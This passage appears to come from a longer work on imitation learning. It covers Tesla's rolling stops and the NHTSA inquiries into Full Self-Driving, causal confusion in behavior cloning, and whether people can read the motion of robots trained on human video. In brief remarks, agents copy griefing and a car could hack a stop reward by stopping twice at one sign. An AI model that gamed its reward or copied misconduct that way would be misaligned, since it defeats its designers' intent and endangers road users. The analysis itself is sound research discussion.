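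The forecasting test proposed earlier for Minecraft could measure how much warning an agent gives before it starts griefing. The pauses would need to come shortly before the first harmful act and at similar moments in harmless sessions. If viewers foresaw the griefing much more often with human griefers than with agents trained on them, the agents would have copied the misconduct without the signs that usually come before it.

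## Tesla's driving system and the habits of human drivers

Griefers are a minority, so a developer could in principle remove their recordings and keep everyone else's. That doesn't work for bad habits that nearly everyone has. One is the rolling stop, in which a driver slows down at a stop sign, looks for traffic and goes through without making the full stop the law requires.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system has made rolling stops too. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, while the person in the driver's seat must keep watching and be ready to take over. Engineers wrote many of the driving rules for early versions. Later versions learned to drive from video of people driving Teslas.

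### A rolling stop with seven conditions

In January 2022, Tesla recalled up to 53,822 cars to remove the rolling stop. The company filed Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States. According to the report, a car would roll through only if all of these conditions held:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
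2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
3. It was traveling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had a good enough view.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla therefore programmed this behavior. The report describes it as a designed function and dates it to a software release on October 20, 2020. Tesla's engineers may have been thinking of how people drive, but the report doesn't give their reasons. The car may have used neural networks to detect pedestrians and other cars, but it decided whether to roll by checking a written list of conditions.

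Anyone with the list could predict the car's rolling stops better than a person's, because people sometimes roll through faster or while a pedestrian is waiting. The behavior was also easy to remove. Tesla met with NHTSA twice that January, decided on January 20 to disable the function, and planned to do so with a software update in early February. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

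### Learning from people who rarely stop

Tesla then replaced its handwritten driving rules with a network trained end to end, meaning it learns to turn camera video directly into driving decisions. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla did this for city driving in early 2024 and for all driving at the end of that September. Dhaval Shroff, who worked on the system, compared it to ChatGPT. According to Teslarati, he said that Tesla processes data on how real drivers acted and trains a network "to mimic that."

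Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated version 12 of the company's driving system, the first end-to-end version, in August 2023. InsideEVs reports that the car slowed down at one stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had "artificially trained" the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

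The 0.5% figure comes from a remark during a demonstration, and it depends heavily on what counts as stopping. A car's sensors can distinguish 0.5 mph from zero, but a driver at that speed may believe the car has stopped. Still, if the figure is roughly right, a system that copied Tesla's drivers faithfully would stop fully at about one stop sign in 200.

Tesla trained its system on examples of good driving, according to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk quoted in Greenspun (2023). Shroff told Isaacson that Tesla used only clips in which people "handled a situation well." Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do.

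That standard would probably remove tailgating and harsh braking, which passengers dislike. It might not remove rolling stops, because few passengers would take away a star for one at an empty intersection.

It would have been difficult for Tesla to remove the habit of rolling through stop signs by choosing clips. If it had a million clips of people at stop signs and kept only those with a full stop, it would have 5,000 left. Isaacson reports that the network didn't work well until it had trained on at least a million clips of driving in general.

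Tesla could also have kept every clip and given more weight to those with full stops. To get a copy that stops 99% of the time, each of these clips would need to count about 19,700 times as much as a rolling one:

(0.005 × 19,700) / (0.005 × 19,700 + 0.995) ≈ 0.99.

With either method, the reason those few drivers stopped would matter. Many of them probably had to wait for a car or a pedestrian. A network trained on their clips could learn to stop fully when someone is crossing and still roll through when nobody is there. To prevent this, Tesla would need clips of people stopping fully at empty intersections, which must be even rarer, or would have to hire drivers to make them. Published details of what "artificially trained" involved are hard to find, and so are measurements of how often later versions of FSD stop fully.

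In 2023, Teslarati reported that a US government study was looking at whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate people who bend traffic rules, for example by creeping at stop signs.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about approving FSD under European rules, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and lists predictability among the properties that emerge from this training. Tesla also argues that the network is incompatible with rules-based, deterministic regulation because it drives by continuous probabilistic optimization. Both claims could be true, since people are fairly predictable to one another without following exact rules. But a learned habit doesn't give a regulator a list to check, the way the seven conditions did.

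### The investigation of traffic violations

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 7, 2025 into traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the case, covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. It reports 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Ten of the incidents injured 23 people in total, and nobody died.

| Reported violation | Complaints | Crash reports from the manufacturer | Media reports |
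|---|---|---|---|
| Entering an intersection on red, or other failures at red lights | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints describe more than one kind of violation, so the rows overlap.

By December 3, the total had grown to 80: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter asking Tesla for data, also included violations at railroad crossings in the suspected defect.

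Tesla was slow to answer NHTSA. According to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla said in January 2026 that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla also said that the search returned many unrelated items, so 8,313 is not a count of violations. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla asked for another extension in February and got it the next day. In March, NHTSA moved the deadline for Tesla's answers about its own tests and software changes to April 13.

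On September 2, 2026, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). The article reports about 80 incidents and mentions no recall. NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation, into how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust, to an engineering analysis, a later stage, after nine crashes, one of them fatal.

We can't tell from the 80 reports how often FSD breaks traffic laws. Tesla says FSD had driven more than 10 billion miles by May 2026, and most violations in that distance would have gone unreported.

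Complaints are an especially poor way to detect habits copied from people, because drivers complain when a car alarms them. Someone who rolls through stop signs every day is unlikely to report a car to the government for doing the same. The more humanlike a violation is, the fewer complaints it should produce. NHTSA does not include rolling through stop signs in its list of violation types, although its definition of the defect is broad enough to cover it. The omission is not evidence that FSD stopped doing it.

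### Human habits and stranger errors

Some of the reported violations, such as speeding near schools, are things that ordinary drivers do on purpose. In October 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, in a fleet of about 1,000 cars. The agency had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). A taxi might speed because the drivers it copied did, but it might also have missed a sign or failed to recognize that the zone was active, and the petition's videos can't show which.

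Human drivers also use the wrong lane at intersections when they don't know the road or want to skip a line of cars.

The red-light reports are more mixed. Plenty of drivers speed up at a yellow light and enter just after it turns red. But NHTSA found that at least some of the FSD cars that crashed had apparently stopped completely at the red light and then driven into the intersection, which an attentive driver would rarely do. According to 新浪网, investigators took this as a sign that the system's decisions, not its vision, might be at fault. NHTSA's opening document does not draw that conclusion, and a car could stop correctly and then misread the light.

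A similar error happened during the version 12 demonstration. Vice reports that the car, which was meant to go straight, started to move when the left-turn light went green, though the light for going straight was still red. Musk braked and said the solution was to give the network more video of traffic lights. A distracted person might make the same mistake, so it's hard to know from one incident whether to call it humanlike.

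Other errors are easier to classify as unlike normal human driving. A driver in Houston complained that the car went through red lights and stopped at green ones, according to AutoGuide's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD*. No attentive driver stops at a green light when the road ahead is clear. Turning onto a road past wrong-way signs is also a mistake people make mainly when drunk, lost or confused.

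When a car fails to stop at a railroad crossing, an observer outside it can't easily tell whether it did so for the same reason a human would. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reports a driver's account of a car that failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train. Some people also drive onto crossings when the lights are flashing, usually to beat the train, but the car may not have detected the train at all.

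In July 2025, a Tesla in New Jersey ran a stop sign and hit a car that was turning left, killing its 82-year-old driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla had reported its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged," but the record doesn't establish whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance. The account also doesn't include the car's speed, so there's no basis for treating the crash as a rolling stop that went wrong.

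NHTSA's main concern is whether the person in the driver's seat can anticipate such behavior. In its opening document, NHTSA asks whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that a driver has no chance to intervene, and in its letter it requests a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation. This would come close to testing whether one observer, the supervising driver, can predict the car. That driver has several seconds of warning before a rolling stop and would probably have done the same. But when a car waits properly at a red light and then sets off, the driver gets no warning, and the car's correct behavior until then encourages the driver to relax.

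Errors can still be predictable to people who have seen them before. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. A local driver could have learned to keep a foot over the brake there, though knowing how people drive would not have helped them anticipate the error. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at that intersection.

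### Braking because the brake light is on

A system trained to copy human drivers can make errors unlike a human's, even when every driver in the recordings drives perfectly. One reason is causal confusion, in which the system responds to something that accompanies the right action instead of to its cause.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) explained the problem using the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. When the driver brakes for a pedestrian, the camera records both the pedestrian and the light, so a network that learns from this video can predict braking from either one.

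The light is the easier clue. Suppose the video has ten frames a second and the driver brakes for three seconds at each stop. The light comes on just after the first braking frame and stays on for the other 29. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on therefore gets 29 of the 30 frames right, without having to recognize pedestrians, who vary in shape and clothing.

But the policy fails on the frame in which the driver decides to brake. If a pedestrian steps out while the policy is driving the car, the brake light on the dashboard is off, so the policy doesn't brake, and the light stays off. It can score 97% on braking frames in the recordings and still never brake on the road. Covering the dashboard would make it drive better, because it would then have to rely on the pedestrian as its cue to brake.

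De Haan and colleagues tested this on simple control tasks and on Atari video games, including Pong. They trained two models to imitate an expert player. One saw the normal game, and the other also saw the expert's previous action, which was added to the picture. The second model predicted the expert's moves in recordings just as well as the first, but played much worse. They also cite a driving experiment in which a model that could see its recent history fit the recordings better than one that couldn't, but crashed more often when it drove.

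Their remedy first trains one network to act on many subsets of the possible clues, by hiding clues at random. It then finds out which subset works, either by letting the network act and measuring its score or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Recorded video alone isn't enough for this second stage. Ten possible clues already give 1,024 subsets, so the method also needs an efficient way to search them.

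In the same year, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, by Felipe Codevilla and colleagues, described a version of the problem that occurs without a dashboard light. In their recordings, a stationary car usually stayed still in the next moment, because most stops last a while. The cloned policy learned to connect low speed with not accelerating. In a driving simulator, it stopped too often and had trouble setting off again. The early Minecraft agents that mostly stood still probably had a similar problem.

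Later work tried to hide the misleading clue automatically. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, by Chuan Wen and colleagues in 2020, trains a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal description of the scene. The policy learns to make that prediction fail while keeping the information it needs to choose the next action.

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Jonathan Spencer and colleagues disputed that causality is the right way to describe the problem. They argued that the copy reaches situations its training data don't cover, which is also the cause of compounding error, and that a simulator can often correct this without more help from an expert. They also reran common tests and found that plain behavior cloning did very well on them, which suggests that the tests were too easy to reveal how serious the problem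 is on real roads. The two explanations lead to different repairs, but under both, accuracy on recordings can hide the failure.

Causal confusion could make a car start moving because the car in the next lane did, or stop at a green light because other cars are slowing. Nobody has shown that it caused any of the incidents NHTSA is investigating. Tesla could test this by replaying the moments before each error with one thing changed, such as the neighboring car removed, and checking whether the network still makes the error.

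### Whether other drivers misjudge careful cars

The strongest practical reason to copy human habits is that other people on the road expect them. If only one driver in 200 stops fully at a stop sign, the driver behind has good reason to expect the car ahead to keep rolling, and might hit it if it stops.

Early crash data fit this worry. In *Rage against the Machine? Google's Self-Driving Cars versus Human Drivers* (2017), Eric Teoh and David Kidd found that the most common crash involving the self-driving test cars of Google, whose project later became Waymo, was a human driver running into the back of one. In *Traffic Accidents with Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Đorđe Petrović and colleagues compared crashes in California and found that rear-end collisions made up a larger share of crashes for automated cars than for ordinary ones, while side impacts and collisions with pedestrians made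 up smaller shares.

An automated car can be hit from behind in a larger share of its crashes even if other drivers predict it as well as they predict ordinary cars. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and another driver hits them from behind in 30. An automated car that avoids 70% of the other 70 crashes would still have 21 of them. If other drivers also hit it from behind 30 times over the same distance, those collisions would be 30 of its 51 crashes, or 59%, compared with 30% for ordinary cars.

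Overall crash rates are therefore more useful. Teoh and Kidd found that Google's cars had 2.19 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, compared with 6.06 for human drivers in the same city. This is only weak evidence that the cars were safer, because the difference was not statistically significant and test drivers could take over from the software. But it does not support the idea that careful driving made the cars more dangerous overall.

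Better evidence would be the rate per mile at which other drivers rear-end automated cars on the same roads, with a separate count of crashes in which the automated car had just stopped where most people would have kept going. Published figures of this kind are hard to find.

An unexpected stop at a stop sign is probably not very dangerous. A following driver who is rolling at 5.6 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to react would travel less than four meters before braking, so most collisions would be low-speed bumps. An automated car could reduce the surprise by slowing earlier and more gradually. Unexpected braking on a fast road is much more dangerous, and human habits are a better guide there, since attentive drivers rarely brake hard for no reason.

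A pedestrian at the crossing or a driver coming from the side may expect a car to roll through the stop, but neither is safer if it does. Copying the habit helps only the driver behind, and it endangers anyone the car fails to notice.

### Adding penalties, rewards and rules

In 2018, Waymo researchers Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale reported in *ChauffeurNet* that imitating human drivers wasn't enough for a driving network to handle complex situations, even with 30 million examples to learn from.

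Causal confusion can occur at a stop sign, for example. A network that sees the car's recent movement can learn to stop only when the car is already slowing down. This works in the recordings because the human driver has always started braking. When the network drives, no one has started braking, so it never stops for the sign.

Bansal and colleagues changed the training in three ways:

- In half of the examples, they hid the car's past movement, so that the network had to look for a reason to stop in the scene itself.
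- They shifted recorded cars off their path and had the network learn to return, which gave it practice at recovering from mistakes that good drivers seldom make.
- They added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so the network no longer learned from imitation alone.

They then checked in simulation what the network was responding to. It stopped when the stop sign was there and drove through when they deleted the sign. A test like this could show whether a car stops for signs or for cross traffic.

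Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo later used reward training in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving, combining imitation with a simple reward that penalized collisions and leaving the road. In the hardest test situations, this policy failed 38% less often than one that only imitated. Imitation alone was already good in easy situations, which the recordings covered well.

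Neither reward would stop a car from rolling through a stop sign at an empty intersection, since there is nothing to hit. A developer would have to reward full stops directly. Under the exponential rule from the opening section, a policy that stops fully 0.5% of the time needs a reward of about 9.9 points per stop to do so 99% of the time. A reward of 5 points would raise the rate only to 43%. Adding 9.9 points has the same effect as counting each clip of a full stop 19,700 times, because 9.9 is the natural logarithm of 19,700. With a reward, the developer doesn't need thousands of good clips, but the car could hack the reward by stopping twice at the same sign to earn more points.

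In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Alex Kendall and colleagues at Wayve, a British company, put a car on a real road with a network that had learned nothing from human driving. The network earned reward for the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over, and it learned to follow a lane in a handful of attempts. This reward trains the car to meet the safety driver's standards. If the driver intervened only to prevent crashes, the car would learn to roll through stop signs, because stopping doesn't add any distance. It would learn to halt if the driver took over at every rolling stop.

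A rule written in code constrains behavior more strictly than a reward does. A developer can let a network propose how to drive and have separate code force a full stop at every stop sign. The rule applies no matter how few human drivers stop fully, and a regulator can read it. But it works only when the car recognizes the sign, just as a rule against attacking villagers would fail if an agent mistook them for trees.

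Waymo's taxis have had trouble with traffic rules as well. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2025 after Waymo vehicles failed to fully slow down or stop for school buses, and that the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own several months later. Human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses, but Claims Journal doesn't say whether Waymo's cars had copied them, failed to recognize the buses' signals, or followed a rule that didn't fit the situation.

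## Whether people can read the motion of robots trained on human video

A person supervising Tesla's driving system usually knows where the car is going and has to anticipate how it will get there. Someone clearing a table beside a robot may not know which object it is about to pick up, and has to work that out from how its arm moves.

### Expected motion and revealing motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Predictability in this sense is narrower than the anticipation described in the opening section, which covers anything an agent might do next.

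Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl but write a note for someone else more carefully. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl, even though the careful writing would be easier to read.

Their formulas start from a cost C, which represents what the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low. In their simplest example, C adds up the squared speed along the path, so a direct, steady reach costs least. For a path ξ,

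Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ]).

For legibility, they assume that the observer keeps updating the probability of each possible goal as the robot moves:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ₀→ₜ) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

G* is the robot's real goal, ξ₀→ₜ is the part of the path the observer has seen by time t, and f(t) gives more weight to earlier moments. The score is a weighted average of the probability the observer gives to G*.

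Suppose a red cup and a green cup stand side by side, with the green one on the right, and the robot's goal is the green one. (The numbers here are invented.) Reaching straight for the cup has a cost of 0.5 and a predictability score of 0.61. Swinging out to the right first has a cost of 2.3 and a score of 0.10, so an observer who knows the goal expects the straight reach.

An observer learns little about the goal from the start of a straight reach for the green cup, because a reach for the red cup would start in almost the same way. But suppose a hand swings right ten times as often when reaching for the green cup as when reaching for the red one. If the observer first thought both cups equally likely, seeing the swing raises the probability of green to 10/11, or about 91%.

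| Moment | Weight | Probability of green, straight reach | Probability of green, swing to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 50% | 91% |
| Second | 3 | 55% | 95% |
| Third | 2 | 70% | 98% |
| Fourth | 1 | 95% | 99% |
| Legibility score | | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The straight reach is about six times as predictable as the swing, but the swing is much more legible. Whether predictability and legibility conflict depends on the other objects on the table. If there were a third cup and the robot were reaching for the middle one, the straight reach would also be the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the outer cups.

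### What people expected of a robot arm

Dragan and colleagues tested this online with 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a robot or a person reaching for one of two objects close together. The robot, HERB, has two arms on a mobile base. For each of the three, one path scored higher on predictability and another on legibility.

Some participants imagined the path first and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. On average, they rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher than the legible ones. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earned more points for being right sooner. They averaged 6.75 points with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones. Guessing at random moments would have earned 2.5. Both differences between the path types were statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation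 in each measure.

The formula for predictability failed for HERB, because people found the robot's swinging path at least as close to what they had imagined as its straight one. Dragan and Srinivasa report that the team then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above.

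Most of the people interviewed expected the human to reach straight for the object. People may therefore expect a robot to move differently from a person doing the same task, so a robot that reproduced a human reach perfectly could still surprise them. Five interviews about one robot are weak evidence, though, and people might expect a more human reach from a robot that looked more like a person.

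Exaggerated motion could also help less on a robot with a more human body. The legible path helped least when a person performed it. Viewers were usually right about the goal but took longer to decide. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human motion that even a slightly odd reach makes them less confident.

### From human hands to robot joints

The robots in that study followed planned paths. Many newer robots learn their movements from first-person video, usually in three steps.

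1. **Hand tracking.** A person wears a camera or headset while doing a task. Software estimates the positions of the wrist and finger joints in each frame, and how the head moved.
2. **Retargeting.** A program converts the person's hand positions into joint angles that put the robot's hand in a similar pose.
3. **Joint training.** A network learns by behavior cloning from the human recordings and from a smaller set of recordings in which people steered the robot remotely.

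The hands are visible in the video, so tracking them gives noisy estimates of the actions directly, without an inverse dynamics model like the Minecraft agent's.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) first trained a network on 20,854 hours of video of people working in places such as homes, shops and factories. The researchers converted the people's hand movements into commands for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. They then trained the network on about 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings of similar tabletop tasks. Finally, they gave it up to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task, such as rolling up a shirt or moving liquid with a syringe. The average success rate was 54% higher than without the earlier training.

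Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy*, trained one network on 26,824 human demonstrations and 1,552 robot demonstrations. In settings unlike those in the robot recordings, this network succeeded in 101 of 170 attempts on a humanoid, and a similar network trained only on robot data succeeded in 59 of 170.

Human video helps some robots more than others. In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues ran the same tests on three robots in different laboratories. Adding human recordings improved performance by up to 30%, but one robot got worse at loading groceries into a bag. The researchers suspect that its body had forced the people steering it to do the task differently from the people in the videos.

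Robots trained on human video still depend on robot recordings. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that human video helps only once a network has trained on diverse enough robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), which studies up to 50,000 hours of human video, also finishes by training on robot demonstrations. The movements a bystander sees may therefore depend heavily on how people steered the robot in those demonstrations, and people are much slower and less dexterous when steering a robot than when using their own hands.

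All of these projects measured whether the robot completed its tasks. Zheng and colleagues also measured how well their network predicted human hand movements in new recordings, and found that the error fell steadily as they added training video. This error measures statistical fit, so it doesn't show whether a person can predict the robot.

### What gets lost in a different body

Timing is the easiest loss to see. People finish these tasks about four times as fast as the humanoid, so Qiu and colleagues slowed all their human recordings by a factor of four. This keeps the relative timing of each movement but stretches a 0.3-second pause to 1.2 seconds, so a natural pause before grasping a cup could look like hesitation.

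A robot can also lose the relative timing. When people reach for a target, the time they take roughly follows Fitts' law,

T = a + b log₂(2D/W),

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants. For a target 2 cm wide, the logarithm is 4.3 at a distance of 20 cm and 5.6 at 50 cm, so the longer reach takes more time, but not two and a half times as much. People can use regularities like this to judge when a hand will arrive, even if they have never heard of the law.

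Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, tested whether a cloned policy would keep this pattern. One person guided a humanoid's arm to a small square 99 times, and a network learned to copy the movements. Fitts' law explained 74% of the variation in the person's timing and 60% of the variation in the network's timing in simulation. The relationship did not hold on the real robot. The arm often reached the target and then circled it instead of stopping, so someone waiting to take an object from that hand wouldn't know when to reach for it.

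The cause isn't clear, because the network received no feedback about the arm's actual position, and gravity pulled the arm off course at long distances. Also, the demonstrations came from guiding the arm by hand, not from video. But the experiment shows how copied timing can disappear between the network and the motors.

Gaze cues can be lost earlier, when researchers prepare the data. People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so Dragan and colleagues cropped the person's head out of their videos. Zheng and colleagues cancel out the head camera's movement when they record how each wrist moves. This stops the network from confusing a turn of the head with a movement of the hand, but the robot learns only what to do with its arms and hands. Qiu and colleagues keep some of the gaze cue because their network also predicts how the head turns. Their robot has a neck with two joints,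 so it can face what it is handling, but unlike a person, it can't glance at a cup without moving its head.

Researchers often restrict body movement before they start recording. Qiu and colleagues asked people to sit upright and put the objects close to them, because the robot couldn't copy the whole-body movements people make without meaning to. Zheng and colleagues kept their robot's base and torso still. Neither robot can signal a reach by leaning, as a person does when they want a cup on the far side of the table.

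These systems match the wrist and fingers but not the elbow, whose position depends partly on the shape of the robot's arm. The hand could therefore follow a human path while the arm bends in a way that no person's would. *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (2022) suggests that matching the whole arm to a human's could make a handover look more humanlike.

### Ratings in place of forecasts

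Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people can predict the motion of robots trained on human video better than that of other robots. The closest studies mostly ask people for their impressions.

In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people judged handwriting movements that a robot had learned from human examples, then rated statements about working with humanlike robots from 1 to 5. The statement on predictability averaged 3.52, a little above neutral, and opinions varied more on it than on preference, trust or willingness to collaborate. These ratings measure what people think humanlike motion would do for them, not whether anyone could guess the robot's next stroke. *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025) also used ratings, asking ten people how confident, hesitant or rushed a robot arm seemed.

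People can give high ratings even when they don't notice how a robot moves. In the 2022 handover study, people rated the robot's trustworthiness and their own understanding of its goals highly, but many said they couldn't tell that its motion had changed between trials. They may have understood the goal simply because they knew the robot was going to hand them something.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose a measure that wouldn't need a new survey for every robot. They would collect human demonstrations of a task, fit a probability model p_H to them, and score a robot's path of N steps as

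(1/N) log p_H(ξ | goal, context).

A higher score means that the robot moved more like the demonstrators, but the measure doesn't favor a perfect copy. Like the machine in the opening section that always brakes, a robot that always passes a vase on the side most people choose would outscore one that varies as people do.

The bigger problem is the assumption that people expect a robot to move as they would, since HERB's observers did not expect that. Pagliarani and colleagues call their score a proxy and want researchers to check it against how accurately people anticipate the robot and how often they step in. They also recommend reporting rare events separately, since one unexplained lunge can outweigh many normal movements.

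*Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025) describes an experiment that could be adapted to test directly whether people can read the motion of robots trained on human video. People took part in handovers with either a human avatar or a robot arm. The avatar's and robot's hands followed identical paths recorded from an actor, with the elbow low, half raised or high. Researchers could add paths from a policy trained on human video and from an ordinary motion planner, and ask people to name the target before the hand arrives. If the learned paths helped people identify the target only when the avatar performed them, the robot's body would be the obstacle.

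### Teaching a policy to show its goal

Researchers can also train a policy to be legible. *Legibility Diffuser*, by Bronars, Cheng and Xu, does this with a diffusion policy, which starts from random motion and removes the noise step by step until a usable movement remains. The network takes the goal as an input, and the method combines its predictions for different goals to push the motion away from what the robot would do for the wrong object. This resembles the formula that exaggerated the effect of instructions on the Minecraft agent STEVE-1.

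Shi, Grislain and colleagues made the amount of exaggeration adjustable in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025). A setting of 1 is meant to produce the most legible path, 0 the most predictable, and −1 the most ambiguous. In a two-dimensional simulated task with two blocks, paths generated at the most legible setting scored 1.96 for one of the blocks, compared with 1.54 for an ordinary diffusion policy and 2.02 for the most legible paths in the training data.

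Exaggerated motion wastes time when the goal is already obvious. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026), the robot therefore exaggerates its motion only when another object lies in an oval region around its route to the goal. The method leaves the original policy unchanged and adds small networks, one trained on the most legible 20% of the demonstrations and another on the most efficient 20%. A similar addition could suit a policy already trained on thousands of hours of human video.

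Both of these later teams trained on computer-generated curves, worked in simulation and scored legibility by formula. One formula that both used adds up the hand's distance from the wrong object, with more weight on early moments. Swinging the hand out farther always raises that score, but at some point it stops helping human observers.

Dragan and Srinivasa had already run into this problem. They showed 297 people a dot following one of seven paths, from the most expected one to a very exaggerated one. Moderate exaggeration helped people identify the goal sooner, but more exaggeration didn't help further. They then showed 90 other people only the first half of three of the paths. People were less confident with the most exaggerated path than with the moderate one, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the path can stray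 from what people expect. They set the limit by testing it on people, and the newer policies would need the same testing.

### Movements made for someone else to see

Most recordings used to train robots show people trying to finish a task. When nobody nearby needs to guess which cup they want, they have no reason to swing a hand to the right to make it clear. A policy that copies them should at best learn the predictable reach. Some contributors to EgoVerse had instructions to keep their hands visible for the camera, but that wouldn't help a partner tell one goal from another.

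The gap is widest when a robot can't do something. Collections of demonstrations tend to contain successes, and Liu and colleagues discarded every trial with an error. A robot that has learned only from successes has no example of how to show that a box is too heavy for it.

*Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018) tested motions designed to show what a robot was trying to do and why it couldn't. People who saw these motions explained the goal correctly significantly more often than people who watched the robot repeatedly fail at the task. The improvement was largest for pushing, because a robot standing next to an object gives little sign that it is trying to push it. It was smaller for lifting a cup, since reaching for the cup already shows the goal. The motions did nothing to complete the task, so copying only successful work would not teach a policy to make them.

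Researchers could collect such movements by recording people working in pairs, with a partner who has to act before the reach is finished, and then recording the same people doing the task alone. If they exaggerated only for the partner, a network that saw the partner in the video could learn to do the same. It would also need recordings of what people do when a partner misunderstands, such as pausing or repeating the gesture. Otherwise it might exaggerate the reach and carry on whether or not the partner had noticed.

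Legible motion seems worth the effort, although the trust it may add is a benefit only if the robot deserves it. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested planned motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggested that predictable and legible motion improved performance, trust and comfort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion made people feel safer and more trusting.

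### When humanlike motion promises too much

Liu and colleagues argue that a humanlike body and humanlike movements lead people to assume that a robot understands them. People may then give it vague instructions, misread its errors or rely on it too much. Liu and colleagues recommend making robots compatible with people instead of as humanlike as possible. They did not test this argument experimentally, and the test they did run included no observers.

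A robot's copied head movements could mislead people. Suppose people in the recordings look up when someone approaches the table, and a robot learns to do the same. A person who sees this will probably assume that the robot has noticed them and will keep its arm out of their way. But the robot may not have learned to move its arm differently when someone is near, especially if few recordings show two people reaching for the same thing.

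Researchers could test for this by asking people who watch the same clip which cup the robot will take and whether it will stop if someone's hand gets in the way. Suppose the robot stops 60% of the time. People who watch a plain arm give it a 60% chance of stopping, while people who watch a humanlike version, with the head turn, give it 90%. Their forecasts would have an average squared error of 0.24 for the plain arm and 0.33 for the humanlike one. The second group might still guess the cup more accurately, in which case researchers who asked only about the cup would count the humanlike motion as a success.

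## Social norms learned from watching without explanation

Someone reaching for a cup may expect a robot to make room, partly because people usually do and partly because people think it rude not to. Video shows what people do, but it shows what they approve of only when somebody reacts.

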